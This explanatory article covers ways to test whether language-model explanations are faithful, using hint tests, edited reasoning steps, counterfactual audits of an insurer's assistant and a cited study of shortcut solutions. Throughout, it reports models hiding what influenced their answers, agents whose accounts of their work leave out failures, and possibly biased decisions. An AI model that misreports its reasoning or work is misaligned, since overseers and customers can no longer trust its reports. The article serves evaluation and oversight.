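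The same team found that rewarding a model for right answers made its explanations more faithful at first. The improvement levelled off with the model acknowledging hints 28% of the time on one benchmark and 20% on another. Unfaithful explanations were longer on average than faithful ones, so length does not indicate faithfulness.

Some answers change by chance, and the calculation should allow for this. Suppose 60 answers switch to the hinted option, but 10 would have switched to it on a second attempt without any hint. The hint then caused about 50 of the switches. If 15 explanations acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgement rate is about 30% (15 of 50), not 25% (15 of 60).

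Low rates on this test don't mean that written reasoning is uninformative in every task, because a model can adopt a hinted answer without working anything out. In MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark cited by Yeadon and colleagues, hidden influences were easier to detect when they shaped the intermediate reasoning than when they mainly affected the final response.

Another test changes a step. In the train example, a researcher could replace "2.25 hours" with "2.5 hours", delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the model relies on the written step, it should now reach 72 km/h. If it still gives 80 km/h, it may have ignored the step or corrected the mistake. A faithful continuation would mention the correction. Deleting the later text is important because, according to work cited by Taşaltı and colleagues, the results of such tests depend on where the text states the answer, not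 on where the calculation takes place.

Passing one of these tests shows only that a particular hint or step had the effect the explanation implies. The explanation may still omit other influences, so researchers should test those most likely to matter in the model's actual use.

An agent's account of its own work can also mislead by leaving something out. It might describe the parts of a task that the agent finished but not the missing file that blocked the rest. Checking each sentence won't reveal the omission, since every sentence may be true. A developer can test for such omissions by deliberately removing a file and comparing the agent's report with the log of what happened.

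### Which check a user needs

A customer who asks an insurer's assistant whether a policy covers a cancelled ferry needs a valid explanation. If the response quotes the right clause and that clause supports the conclusion, how the model reached the conclusion hardly matters.

An auditor who suspects that the assistant treats some nationalities more harshly needs evidence about whether its explanations are faithful, because it could cite a genuine clause in every refusal and still apply the clauses more strictly to some customers. The auditor can resubmit the same claims with only the nationality changed and see whether the decisions change.

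A company may also require a particular method, such as reading the list of exclusions before confirming cover. A valid explanation doesn't prove that the model used that method. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied science and mathematics solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut, such as guessing or numerical search, instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Their judges found such shortcuts in 8.2% to 44.1% of right answers, depending on the model.

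One problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given product. The model estimated their size, searched nearby numbers and found six primes whose product matched. A number has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves that the answer is right. The solution is therefore valid, although it doesn't use the intended method and Ren and colleagues count it as an invalid shortcut.

The reported shortcut rates are uncertain because the judges missed 39% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of proper solutions on a sample labelled by experts. The rates are lower bounds only where shortcuts are common, although the team treats them as lower bounds without that condition. If 10% of solutions used a shortcut, judges with those error rates would flag about 21%.

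Instructions can discourage shortcuts. When Ren and colleagues told models to avoid them and allowed them to abstain, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest version. The share of problems solved correctly without a detected shortcut fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost correct answers had therefore relied on shortcuts, but the instruction also prevented some proper solutions.

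To prove that a required step took place, the insurer needs a record that the model didn't write. A program can retrieve the exclusions for every claim, pass them to the model and log that it has done so. The log proves that the model received the exclusions, but not that they affected its decision. To test whether they did, the insurer can add an exclusion for cancelled ferries to a test policy and check whether the model now refuses the claim.
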